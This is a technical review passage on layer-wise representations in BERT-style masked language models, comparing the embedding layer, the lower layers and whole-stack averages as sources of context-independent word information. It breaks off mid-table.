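# Contextualised and uncontextualised representations in masked language models, and which layer best holds context-independent information

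## What the embedding layer and the deeper layers contain

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to restore hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and later examples include RoBERTa (2019) and ModernBERT (2024). The model turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and each layer then updates that vector with information from the rest of the sentence. At the bottom of the network, "bank" has essentially the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but the two vectors differ in higher layers.

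Researchers have used different layers to study what a masked language model has learned about a word such as "bank" in general, apart from any one sentence. Some use the embedding layer at the bottom of the model, some use the first few layers above it, and others average all the layers, treating the information as spread throughout. Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, noted that earlier work typically used either the embedding layer alone or an average of all the layers, and judged both suboptimal for a wide range of languages and tasks. The choice of layer also affects the many studies of what language models learn that use the embedding layer as a baseline for results from deeper layers. A badly chosen baseline can lead researchers to overstate what the deeper layers contribute.

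Most of the measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and concern BERT and RoBERTa. They still apply to these models, whose weights have not changed. New studies of BERT were still appearing in 2026.

### One sentence through BERT

Before BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented in *BERT*, processes the sentence "The kitten sat on the river bank.", a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces. The Stanford lecture slides by Potts, *Distributed word representations*, show "kitten" split into "kit" and "##ten", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. The tokeniser also adds a special marker at each end of the sentence, which brings the total to eleven tokens, and "bank" is the ninth.

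Next comes a lookup. The model holds a table with one row of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and it fetches the eleven rows. To each row it adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence and a vector for its segment, because BERT can read two stretches of text at once and needs to tell them apart:

layer 0 vector = token row + position vector + segment vector

BERT's code then normalises the sum, rescaling the numbers to a standard range. The result is the embedding layer, or layer 0. At this point, no information has passed from one token to another.

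Twelve transformer layers follow, and each does two things. The attention step moves information between tokens. From every token's current vector the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the rest of the operation. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights with a sum of one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights:

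Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

BERT-base runs twelve attention operations in parallel in each layer. The feed-forward step then works on each token separately, widening its vector to 3,072 numbers, applying a simple non-linear function and shrinking it back to 768.

The layer adds the output of each step to the running vector and normalises the sum, so the rule is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this order "post-layer normalization" and names BERT as an example. The addition matters here because it gives the original token vector a direct route to the top of the network, although the vector goes through 24 rounds of adding and rescaling on the way.

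In a second sentence, "The kitten ran past the city bank", the word "bank" has the same position as in the first. The model looks up the same token vector and adds the same position and segment vectors, so the two vectors for "bank" are identical at layer 0. In layer 1, attention takes a weighted average over "sat", "on" and "river" in the first sentence and over "ran", "past" and "city" in the second, so the two vectors differ from that layer on. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) makes the same contrast with "bank account" and "bank of the river". Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give "bank" one vector for both phrases, while BERT uses the words on both sides from its lowest layer up.

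An occurrence is one use of a word in a sentence. A contextualised representation is the vector of an occurrence at layer 1 or above. An uncontextualised representation is a vector that the model has not yet mixed with other tokens, which in practice means layer 0. A static embedding is one fixed vector per word, either trained directly, as with word2vec and fastText, or computed from a trained model like BERT.

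Many studies have examined how this mixing changes representations from layer to layer. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), work on early models found surface features and word forms in the lower layers, syntax in the middle, and meaning and context at the top. *TopoAlign* (2026) found that BERT's layer 3 mostly groups occurrences of the same word, while layer 12 groups words by semantic category.

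### Position at layer 0

The match to the last digit depended on "bank" being in ninth place in both sentences. Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, use the examples "open a bank account" and "on the river bank", where "bank" is the third and fourth word respectively. BERT looks up the same embedding row for both but adds different position vectors, so even the layer 0 vectors differ. Potts makes this point about BERT in general.

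A token's vector at layer 0 includes a position vector, so it depends on the token's position but not on the other words in the sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) treats layer 0 as "not contextualized" and uses it as a baseline, which is fair apart from this dependence on position. Researchers who want a vector that is the same in every sentence can use the rows of the embedding table instead. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) does this, sorting the 50,265 rows of RoBERTa-base's table into 200 clusters.

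In ModernBERT, a token's layer 0 vector is the same wherever the token appears. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, replaced the position vectors with rotary position encoding, which adds position information only inside attention. According to *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026), the attention layer rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the match between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. The same layer number also corresponds to a different relative depth in the two models. Layer 5 is less than a quarter of the way through ModernBERT-base, which has 22 layers, but more than 40% of the way through BERT-base.

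### What training asks of the layers

BERT learns its embedding table and all its layers together, from the same task. Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random, and the model has to predict each original token from the final-layer vector at that position. They replace 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leave the other 10% unchanged. In their example, random replacement turns "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple".

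The mixture is used because the mask marker does not appear when people later adapt the model to a real task, so training on masks alone would create a mismatch. The random and unchanged cases also mean that any ordinary-looking token may be one the model has to predict, and may be wrong. This pushes the model to keep a contextual representation of every token, not just the masked ones. The BERT paper says that the unchanged cases bias the representation towards the observed word, and that random replacement affects too few tokens (1.5% of the total) to harm the model.

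When the masking rule leaves a selected word unchanged, the model must predict that same word, but when the rule substitutes a random word, the model must predict the original. Training therefore favours a top layer that retains the input word but lets the rest of the sentence override it. This is a reason to expect some context-independent information in every layer.

BERT uses its embedding table both to look up input tokens and to score candidate outputs, as Vaswani and colleagues' model did. Each row therefore has to work both as a word's input vector and as a target for predicting that word, so training pushes words that fit the same gaps toward similar rows. This makes it less surprising that Grindrod and Grindrod found many clusters of rows that share a meaning. They had set out to test whether the rows are only placeholders and meaning enters only with attention.

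Soricut and Lan (2019) similarly write in *ALBERT* that input embeddings need to learn a context-independent representation of "bank", and that the hidden layers need to refine it into one for finance and another for rivers. They therefore cut the input vectors to 128 numbers and kept 768 in the hidden layers. The score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, fell only from 80.4 to 80.3. This suggests that the model needs little space to store context-independent information about a word, but it does not show which layer is best for reading that information.

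BERT's second training task, predicting whether one stretch of text follows another, matters less here. Warner and colleagues left it out of ModernBERT and raised the masking rate to 30%.

### Depth and context are different things

The layer a representation comes from is separate from whether the model was given the word in context, though the two are easy to confuse. Representations can be taken from layer 0 or layer 5 whether the word is presented alone or in a sentence.

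| | Word fed in alone | Word inside a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Token row plus position and segment | The same, usually with another position vector |
| Layer 5 | Five rounds of processing, no sentence | Five rounds of processing, sentence mixed in |

When the input is only "bank", BERT receives three tokens, the word and the markers [CLS] and [SEP], and runs all its layers on them. Attention can mix in only the markers, so the vector at layer 5 depends on the word alone, just as the word's row in the embedding table does. Researchers call this procedure isolated encoding. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, call it "decontextualized" and warn that the input is unnatural, since the word probably never appeared by itself in training. A good score for an isolated word at layer 5 is therefore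 weak evidence about the layer 5 vector of the same word in running text.

*A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings* (2026) does the reverse, keeping the sentence and removing the word. It replaces the target word with a mask token and takes the vector at that position, to obtain a representation without the word's own lexical type. It averages the last four layers of BERT-base, a common choice in work on meaning in context.

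### Three meanings of the question

Context-independent information, also called type-level information, is what a vector encodes about a word that holds across its uses. Which layer reflects it best depends on the criterion, and there are at least three: how little the layer's vectors change with the sentence, how well they agree with human judgements of words out of context, and how much one can recover from them about the word.

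Stability is the easiest to define. Ethayarajh measures it with self-similarity, the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of one word in n different sentences:

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) × the sum of cos(vⱼ, vₖ) over all ordered pairs with j ≠ k

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a layer did no contextualising, a word's vectors would be the same in every context and its self-similarity would be 1. Raw self-similarity can be misleading because of anisotropy, the tendency of all vectors in a layer to point in similar directions. If a word has a self-similarity of 0.95 in a layer where two unrelated words typically score 0.99, its occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average similarity of randomly sampled words. Rogue dimensions, one to five coordinates with extreme values,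 can also dominate cosine similarity in some layers. One remedy is to standardise the vectors first, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

The embedding layer scores highest on this test of stability almost by construction. A table of random numbers with one row per word would also be perfectly stable, yet it would carry no meaning. Stability therefore shows that context is absent, but not that the vectors contain anything useful. It also doesn't track ambiguity very well. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" have some of the least stable vectors, apparently because they appear in such varied contexts and not because they have many senses.

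Another test is how well a layer's vectors reproduce human ratings, made without context, of how similar two words are. A layer does better on this test if it places "coast" near "shore". The vectors for "coast" can vary from sentence to sentence, provided that their average lies in the right place. A layer can therefore match human ratings better than another layer whose vectors vary less across sentences, as several of BERT's lower layers do.

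Recoverability is how much information can be extracted from a vector with some training. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's vectors. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, trained probes to rebuild a word's input embedding from the hidden layers of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The cosine between the rebuilt and real embeddings fell from 0.84 at the first hidden layer to 0.64 at the third. They also trained probes to predict the word's meaning in its sentence, represented by the average embedding of substitutes that people had suggested. There the cosine fell only from 0.61 to 0.58.

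A token's row in the embedding table already identifies the token, so no higher layer can contain more information about it as a type. Higher layers can only make that information easier for a simple probe to find. Words split into several pieces are the exception, because the row for "kit" doesn't show that "##ten" comes next, and the model has to combine the pieces into "kitten" in higher layers.

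Researchers disagree about which layers are best partly because they are not all answering the same one of these questions. Arguments for the embedding layer rely on stability, those for the first few layers above it rely mostly on human ratings, and those for the whole stack rely on how much information can be extracted after averaging or rescaling. These kinds of evidence overlap considerably, and some of the disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same test. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) criticises the wider literature for a similar problem. Different studies use probes, similarity scores between layers or geometric quantities, and researchers have rarely combined these under one protocol.

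### Getting one vector per word

Above layer 0, a word has one vector per occurrence, but the tests with human ratings need a single vector for each word. If a word is split into several pieces, the vectors of those pieces must be combined first. Bommasani and colleagues tried the minimum, the maximum, the mean and the last piece, and the mean worked best.

Isolated encoding takes the least computation, with one pass through the model per word. Averaging over contexts requires collecting sentences that contain the word, running each through the model, and taking the mean of the word's vectors at a given layer. Bommasani and colleagues found that averages beat isolated words by a substantial margin, and that the best-scoring layer tends to be higher when more sentences are used. Vulić and colleagues also found that averages do better, but often by a small margin. On matching English words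 to their Finnish translations, isolated words scored 0.486 and averages over ten contexts scored 0.503. Going from ten contexts to a hundred added little. They also advise leaving the two special markers out of the average, since including them made the vectors worse on every task. At layer 0 the choice between isolated encoding and averaging hardly matters, because averaging there returns the token row plus an average position vector.

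Ethayarajh used a third method, the first principal component, which is the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation among a word's vectors. That share is σ₁² / Σσᵢ², where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the vectors for the word's occurrences. It is an upper limit on how well any one fixed vector could replace the word's contextualised vectors. After correction for anisotropy, it averaged under 5% in every layer of BERT. First principal components from BERT's lower layers still beat GloVe and fastText on most word benchmarks, because a single vector can miss nearly all of the variation between sentences and still match how people judge the word. According to *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings* (2021), the matrix grows with every added context and the computation becomes demanding.

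Any of these methods can also average over layers. Vulić and colleagues, for example, average layers 0 through n to test whether the information is spread across layers.

### Scoring the vectors

The most common score is Spearman's rank correlation with human similarity ratings. It compares two rankings of the same word pairs, one by cosine similarity and the other by average human rating. With n pairs and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues used four sets of rated word pairs, with 4,917 pairs in total, and Vulić and colleagues used one set of 1,888 pairs in each of several languages.

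Analogies test directions in the embedding space as well as distances. To answer "walk is to walked as jump is to what?", one computes jump − walk + walked and finds the nearest word other than those three. Vulić and colleagues ran 99,200 such questions. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Ethayarajh cautions that the ability to solve analogies is not a perfect proxy for embedding quality.

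Probes can find information that cosine similarity misses, but because they are trained, it can be hard to tell what the probe learned from what the vectors contained. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues used only methods with no trainable parameters. A control by Vulić and colleagues shows how serious the problem is. Their probe used two words' vectors to classify the relation between the words into one of five classes: synonym, antonym, broader or narrower term, part and whole, or no relation. The classes were balanced, so guessing would score about 0.2. With random vectors in place of BERT's, the probe scored 0.473 in English and 0.512 in German, presumably because each word kept the same random vector throughout and the probe could learn which words tend to go with which answer.

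## The case for the embedding layer

The main argument for layer 0 is that its vectors cannot carry information from the rest of the sentence, because attention has not yet mixed in any other word. This follows from how the model works, so it needs no experiment. If the layer 5 vector for "bank" lies close to the one for "money", the reason could be either the word itself or its sentence, whereas at layer 0 the sentence is ruled out. Researchers often use layer 0 as the baseline for probes for the same reason.

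A layer 0 vector also doesn't depend on anyone's choice of text. Vulić and colleagues averaged over a million sentences, and encoded words in isolation when they never occurred in them. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) collected 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word and dropped the words that had too few. If most of the sampled sentences use "bank" in its financial sense, the average will also be skewed towards that sense. The embedding table has a row for every token in its vocabulary, and that row is the same for everyone. This saves little work in practice, though, since ten sentences per word are usually enough for an average.

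### Cosine similarity at layer 0

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If all 768 coordinates mattered equally, each would contribute about 0.13% of the total cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the actual shares on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then deleted the coordinate with the largest share and used r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, to measure how well cosines computed without it predicted the original ones.

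| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.999 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.154 | 54% | 0.894 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.224 | 79% | 0.580 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 0 | 0.143 | 73% | 0.810 |
| RoBERTa, layer 1 | 0.442 | 85% | 0.509 |

In BERT, deleting one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changes which pairs of vectors look similar at layer 11, but changes almost nothing at the embedding layer (layer 0). Raw cosine similarity at layer 0 therefore reflects the whole vector. The embedding layer has less of an advantage in RoBERTa, where one dimension already dominates at layer 0, though the problem is worse at layer 1.

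This point in favour of layer 0 applies only to uncorrected cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, the upper layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Euclidean distance also avoids most of the problem in BERT, where the same deletion leaves an r² above 0.96 in every layer up to the eighth.

### One table for reading and predicting

BERT and RoBERTa use the same table to look up input tokens and to score predictions, as Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, note. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write out the scoring step. BERT passes the top-layer vector at a masked position through one more small layer and a normalisation. Call the result h. The score of each candidate word w is then

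score(w) = h · e_w + c_w

where e_w is the word's row in the embedding table and c_w is a constant for that word. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so for any two words a and b

log(p(a) / p(b)) = h · (e_a − e_b) + (c_a − c_b)

Only h changes with the sentence. If "sofa" and "couch" are about equally likely in every sentence, h · (e_a − e_b) must stay nearly constant, and the simplest way for the model to do that is to give the two words similar rows. The embedding table therefore reflects the contexts in which each word appeared during training, which is a good reason to expect to find meaning at layer 0.

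Using one table for both input and output has a drawback, because a good prediction target may not be the best input. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, a left-to-right model that predicts each token from the ones before it. One version had a shared table and the other had separate input and output tables. The researchers fitted a linear map between each pair of tables and measured the average cosine between matching rows. The shared table scored 0.719 against the separate output table but only 0.525 against the separate input table. During the first thousand training steps, about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared table came from the output side.

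By this measure, a row in a shared table resembles a prediction target more than an input vector. The evidence comes from single training runs, and the two versions of OLMo were also trained on different versions of the data. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to models that don't process text from left to right. BERT's extra layer before the scoring step could also change how closely its rows resemble input vectors or prediction targets.

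Chung and colleagues tested a masked model directly, although they measured its performance on tasks and not the contents of its table. They trained multilingual BERT with separate full-size input and output tables instead of one shared table, and its average score on a set of multilingual tasks rose only from 62.3 to 62.7. Cutting the input table from 768 to 128 numbers per token then lowered the score by 2.5 points, and cutting the output table by the same amount lowered it by 2.6. Both the input and output roles seem to use the extra space, at least with a vocabulary of 120,000 tokens covering more than a hundred languages.

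### Frequency and position

The table holds some information about word frequency. The normalisation that produces h ends by adding a fixed vector, b, so each word's score is raised or lowered by b · e_w, which is the same in every sentence. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed b from BERT-base, the model gave too much probability to rare words and too little to common ones. The divergence between its average predictions and the real word frequencies rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

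For this to work, rows of common words must lie further along the direction of b than rows of rare words. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed that direction from every row in BERT-base, the average cosine between rows fell from 0.15 to 0.09. So about 40% of that average similarity comes from a direction that mostly tracks frequency, and two rare words can have similar vectors at layer 0 partly because both are rare.

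The link between a row's length and its token's frequency probably comes from the table's role in prediction. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in training, row length varied with token frequency in both the shared table and the separate output table, but stayed close to its starting value in the separate input table.

A word's frequency is context-independent information in the strict sense, since it is the same across all of the word's uses. But frequency isn't meaning, so anyone who uses layer 0 to study meaning should check that frequency doesn't explain the result.

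Position is the other unwanted ingredient. Leaving aside the segment vector and the normalisation, the dot product of word a in place i and word b in place j is

(e_a + p_i) · (e_b + p_j) = e_a · e_b + e_a · p_j + p_i · e_b + p_i · p_j

The similarity between two layer-0 vectors depends partly on the words and partly on their positions, so two unrelated words that are both third in their sentences look more similar because they share a position vector. Rows of the embedding table avoid this problem because they contain no position vector. Encoding each word in isolation largely avoids it too, because every single-token word then has the same position. Averaging layer-0 vectors over many sentences is less effective, because a word that often opens a sentence, such as "however", has a different average position vector from one that rarely does.

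### Words with no row of their own

The case for layer 0 is weakest for words that the tokeniser splits. BERT cuts "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "##hi" and "##king". No row stands for the whole word, so the usual approach at layer 0 is to average three rows:

v(hitchhiking) = (e_hitch + e_##hi + e_##king) / 3

Of these pieces, only "hitch" has much to do with the word's meaning. The row for "##king" is shared by every word that contains that piece, and here it has nothing to do with kings. Averaging the pieces also ignores their order. "Ashtray" splits more meaningfully, into "ash" and "##tray", while "saltshaker" becomes "salts", "##hak" and "##er".

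Split words are common. Vulić and colleagues extracted vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each language, and English BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so at least two-thirds of the English words on such a list have no row of their own in its embedding matrix. The usual tests contain few of these words. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) found that BERT leaves both words whole in 96% of the pairs in SimLex-999 and 95% of those in WS353, two standard sets of human ratings. A good score for layer 0 on either set is therefore very little evidence of how well it represents words like "hitchhiking".

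Garí Soler and colleagues built a set of word pairs from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy, and used closeness in the hierarchy as the reference score for similarity. They averaged each word's BERT vectors over ten sentences. For nouns with a single sense, the best correlation with the reference scores was 0.49 when BERT split neither word into subwords, 0.41 when it split one and 0.43 when it split both. The gap between split and unsplit words was widest in the early layers and narrowed with depth, because the vectors of split words improved faster.

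Rarity explains only part of the gap, which persisted among words of similar frequency (0.52, 0.47 and 0.44). Results for CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word's vector from its characters, were much more stable across layers, which also suggests that splitting is the cause. Among nouns with several senses, however, split ones did about as well as whole ones, even in the first layers. WordNet is also an imperfect yardstick, since its correlation with human ratings is only 0.55 for the nouns in SimLex-999.

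### How early layers put a word back together

The most detailed studies of this process concern left-to-right models. Each token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last piece of a word is the first whose vector can represent the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector of a word's last piece from various layers of Llama 2 7B and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in up to 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, it did not produce the full word with a vector from any layer.

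In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to recover the identity of a token and its neighbours from a single vector. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers on the last piece of a word, but not on other tokens. Feucht and colleagues think the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the word.

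Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". The last piece is the same in both words, so its vector at layer 0 cannot distinguish them. Busigin and Pinter then copied one attention output, from the second transformer layer, out of the run on "poor" and into the run on "error". The final vector came out closer to "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this change closed an average of 53% of the gap between the two words. Attention brings in a weak signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the piece already there.

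Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors, which BERT also has. If the pattern holds for masked models, ModernBERT should assemble split words in fewer layers than BERT.

The process could differ in a masked model, because every piece can draw on every other piece from the first layer, so the word's information doesn't have to collect in the last piece. This may be why averaging the pieces worked better for Garí Soler and colleagues than keeping only the longest one. BERT's representations of split words also improve with depth, which is consistent with the model combining the pieces in its early layers. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in several left-to-right models,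 adding the vectors of two pieces gave a closer match to the whole word's vector when the model had processed the pieces together.

### A constant vector and an informative one

For split words, layer 0 holds only the vectors of the separate pieces, and a representation of the whole word forms in some later layer. The case for layer 0 is much stronger for whole words. But encoding a word in isolation also gives a constant vector at layer 5, and that vector has passed through weights that may store further knowledge of the word. Kaplan and colleagues found signs of such storage in Llama 2, where a feed-forward step added information pointing to the full word in 85% of the cases they examined.

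The embedding layer (layer 0) gives a word the same vector in every context, but that vector is not necessarily the most informative one about the word, so whether later layers improve on it has to be measured. In BERT, layers 1 to 5 match human ratings better than the embedding layer does, while in RoBERTa the embedding layer matches them best.

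## The case for the first few layers above it

The case for the lower layers of BERT rests mainly on two studies. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors vary less between sentences in the lower layers than in the upper ones, and that fixed vectors built from the lower layers do better on tests of word meaning. Vulić and colleagues scored every layer from 0 to 12, and the best scores all came from layers 1 to 5.

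### Stability falls with depth

Ethayarajh compared BERT-base with ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, and GPT-2, a transformer that reads from left to right. The sentences came from the 2012 to 2016 shared tasks on sentence similarity, which suited the purpose because the same words recur in them in different contexts. For example, one sentence describes a dog running on a road and another describes a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh dropped words that appeared in fewer than five contexts and computed the self-similarity of the rest in every layer.

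Ethayarajh estimated anisotropy from 1,000 random word occurrences per layer and corrected for it, so a score of 0 means that a word's occurrences are no more alike than random words are. In all three models, the corrected score fell almost steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In BERT, words in the same sentence also moved apart in the upper layers, though they stayed closer to each other than random words are. Blending each word with its neighbours would pull the words of a sentence together, as happens in ELMo, so BERT does more than that.

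Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, reached the same result without cosines and with far more data, about 12 million token vectors from 739,106 sentences. They split the total variance of a layer's vectors into two parts:

total variance = variance within words + variance between words

The part within words is the scatter of each token's occurrences around that token's own average. The part between words is the scatter of those averages around the overall average. The share within words rose with depth in all six models tested, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

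### Does a fixed vector explain under 5%?

Ethayarajh found that a static embedding explains under 5% of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer of all three models, and *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) still cites this as an established result. The finding seems to count against every layer, because if it meant that a word's occurrences have almost nothing in common, there would be little context-independent information above layer 0.

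The figure is hard to reconcile with Ethayarajh's formula, which divides the largest squared singular value of the matrix of a word's n vectors by the sum of all of them. Suppose every vector has length 1. The sum of the squared singular values is then n. The largest one is the highest value that the sum of (vⱼ · d)² can reach for any direction d of length 1. One candidate for d is the direction of the word's average vector, m. With that choice, the average of vⱼ · d is |m|, and the average of some squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so

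share of the first component ≥ |m|² = S + (1 − S)/n

where S is the word's raw self-similarity. The share can therefore never be lower than the self-similarity. If a word's vectors are identical, S is 1 and the share is 100%, which is also what Ethayarajh, writing for the Stanford AI Lab blog, expects when a model does no contextualising.

Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, applied the same algebra to the tokens of a sentence. If L vectors each have a dot product of a with themselves and b with each other, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products is a + b(L − 1). Setting a = 1 and b = S gives the bound above. They also found that the average vector and the first component point in almost the same direction in BERT's last layer, with a mean cosine of 0.9994 on news text. So the bound should usually be close to the true share.

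The share measured in BERT is far above 5%. For vectors of any length, the bound becomes |m|² divided by the average squared length, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira report both quantities for two words at layer 6. The average vector accounts for 239.9 out of 494.1 (49%) for "once" and 404.5 out of 485.6 (83%) for "winked".

Ethayarajh's own results for ELMo raise the same problem. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so its self-similarity there is 1.0 and the formula must return 100%. The correction for anisotropy could not reduce that to 5%, because ELMo's input layer is the one layer in the study where the vectors of random words do not point in similar directions. Either the claim about "all layers" leaves out the input layer, or the calculation differed from the formula.

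One likely difference is centring. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average vector before finding directions, but the formula as printed does not. With centring, the result is the share of the variation around the word's own average that lies along one line. For "winked", centring removes 83% of the squared length, so a first component that explained 5% of the remainder would cover less than 1% of the original total.

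Even after centring, n vectors span at most n − 1 directions, so the first component's share is at least 1/(n − 1). For a word with five contexts, the minimum in Ethayarajh's data, that is 25%, and a word needs at least 22 contexts before its share can drop below 5%. Yet the paper puts BERT's average below 5% even before the correction for anisotropy. The statistics released with the paper's code are high because, according to the accompanying notes, they lack that correction. It is therefore safer to read the 5% as a corrected figure, meaning the word's share minus the share for random words, in percentage points.

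A low share after centring is also quite ordinary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports centred shares for all words together in Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right model. The first component explained 5% at the embedding layer and 93% in the middle of the network, while in untrained copies of the model it explained between 3.7% and 5.0% at every layer. The share depends on the shape of the cloud of vectors, so a word whose vectors barely move can still have a low share if its small movements go in many directions.

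If Ethayarajh's figure does refer to centred data, it supports the paper's conclusion that BERT doesn't seem to pick one of a few sense vectors for each occurrence of a word. If BERT did, a word with two distinct senses would have two clusters, and the line between them would account for much of the variation. But the figure is no evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that a fixed vector is a poor stand-in for a word's occurrences, because centring removes the average vector, which is itself the fixed vector.

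The 49% and 83% figures overstate what is specific to each word, because anisotropy makes the average vectors of all words partly the same. Splitting the variance into within-word and between-word parts handles this better. The between-word share is the variance explained by knowing which word it is, and it shrinks with depth. On this measure, too, a fixed vector represents a word best in the lower layers.

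### Word tests on Ethayarajh's vectors

Ethayarajh also evaluated each word's first principal component on nine standard tests. This only makes sense for uncentred vectors, because a component of centred vectors gives a direction in which the word's vectors vary, not where they lie. According to Wang and colleagues' result, the uncentred component is nearly the word's average vector.

| Test | GloVe | fastText | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 2 | BERT layer 11 | BERT layer 12 |
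|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, similarity ratings | 0.194 | 0.239 | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.221 | 0.233 |
| MEN, relatedness ratings | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| WS353, ratings | 0.339 | 0.432 | 0.394 | 0.383 | 0.319 | 0.325 |
| RW, ratings of rare words | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Google analogies | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.175 | 0.184 |
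| MSR analogies | 0.312 | 0.289 | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.290 | 0.307 |
| SemEval-2012, degrees of a relation | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| BLESS, grouping into categories | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.360 |
| AP, grouping into categories | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.289 | 0.294 |

Layer 1 beats layer 12 on all nine tests, beats GloVe on seven and beats fastText on six. Layers 1 and 2 have similar scores. Ethayarajh left out layers 3 to 10 because their scores fell between those of layers 2 and 11.

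The comparison with GloVe and fastText is somewhat uncertain because their scores are oddly low. GloVe usually reaches a correlation of around 0.7 on MEN, but here it reaches only 0.216. This is probably because the sentence collection contains only some of the words in these tests. That would affect every column, so the ranking of BERT's layers is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

The table has no column for layer 0, so it cannot show that layer 1 improves on the embedding layer. Ethayarajh attributes better performance on these tests to less dependence on context. If that were the only factor, layer 0 should do best.

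### Scoring every layer

Vulić and colleagues included layer 0. They worked with English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, using a separate BERT-base model for each language as well as multilingual BERT. The sentences came from European Parliament proceedings for English, German and Finnish, United Nations documents for Russian and Chinese, and news for Turkish.

They used five tasks, three of which were the similarity ratings, analogies and relation classification described earlier. The other two tested pairs of languages. For word translation, they learned a mapping from one language's vectors to the other's using 5,000 known translation pairs, then checked how highly the correct translation ranked for another 2,000 pairs. For document retrieval, they represented queries in one language and documents in another as weighted sums of the mapped word vectors, and ranked the documents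 by cosine similarity to the query.

Their breakdown by single layer covers three of the languages and four of these tasks, leaving out relation classification. Each word's vector is averaged over 100 sentences, excluding the special markers. The table shows the lowest six layers and two of the higher ones, and the best score in each row is in bold.

| Task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
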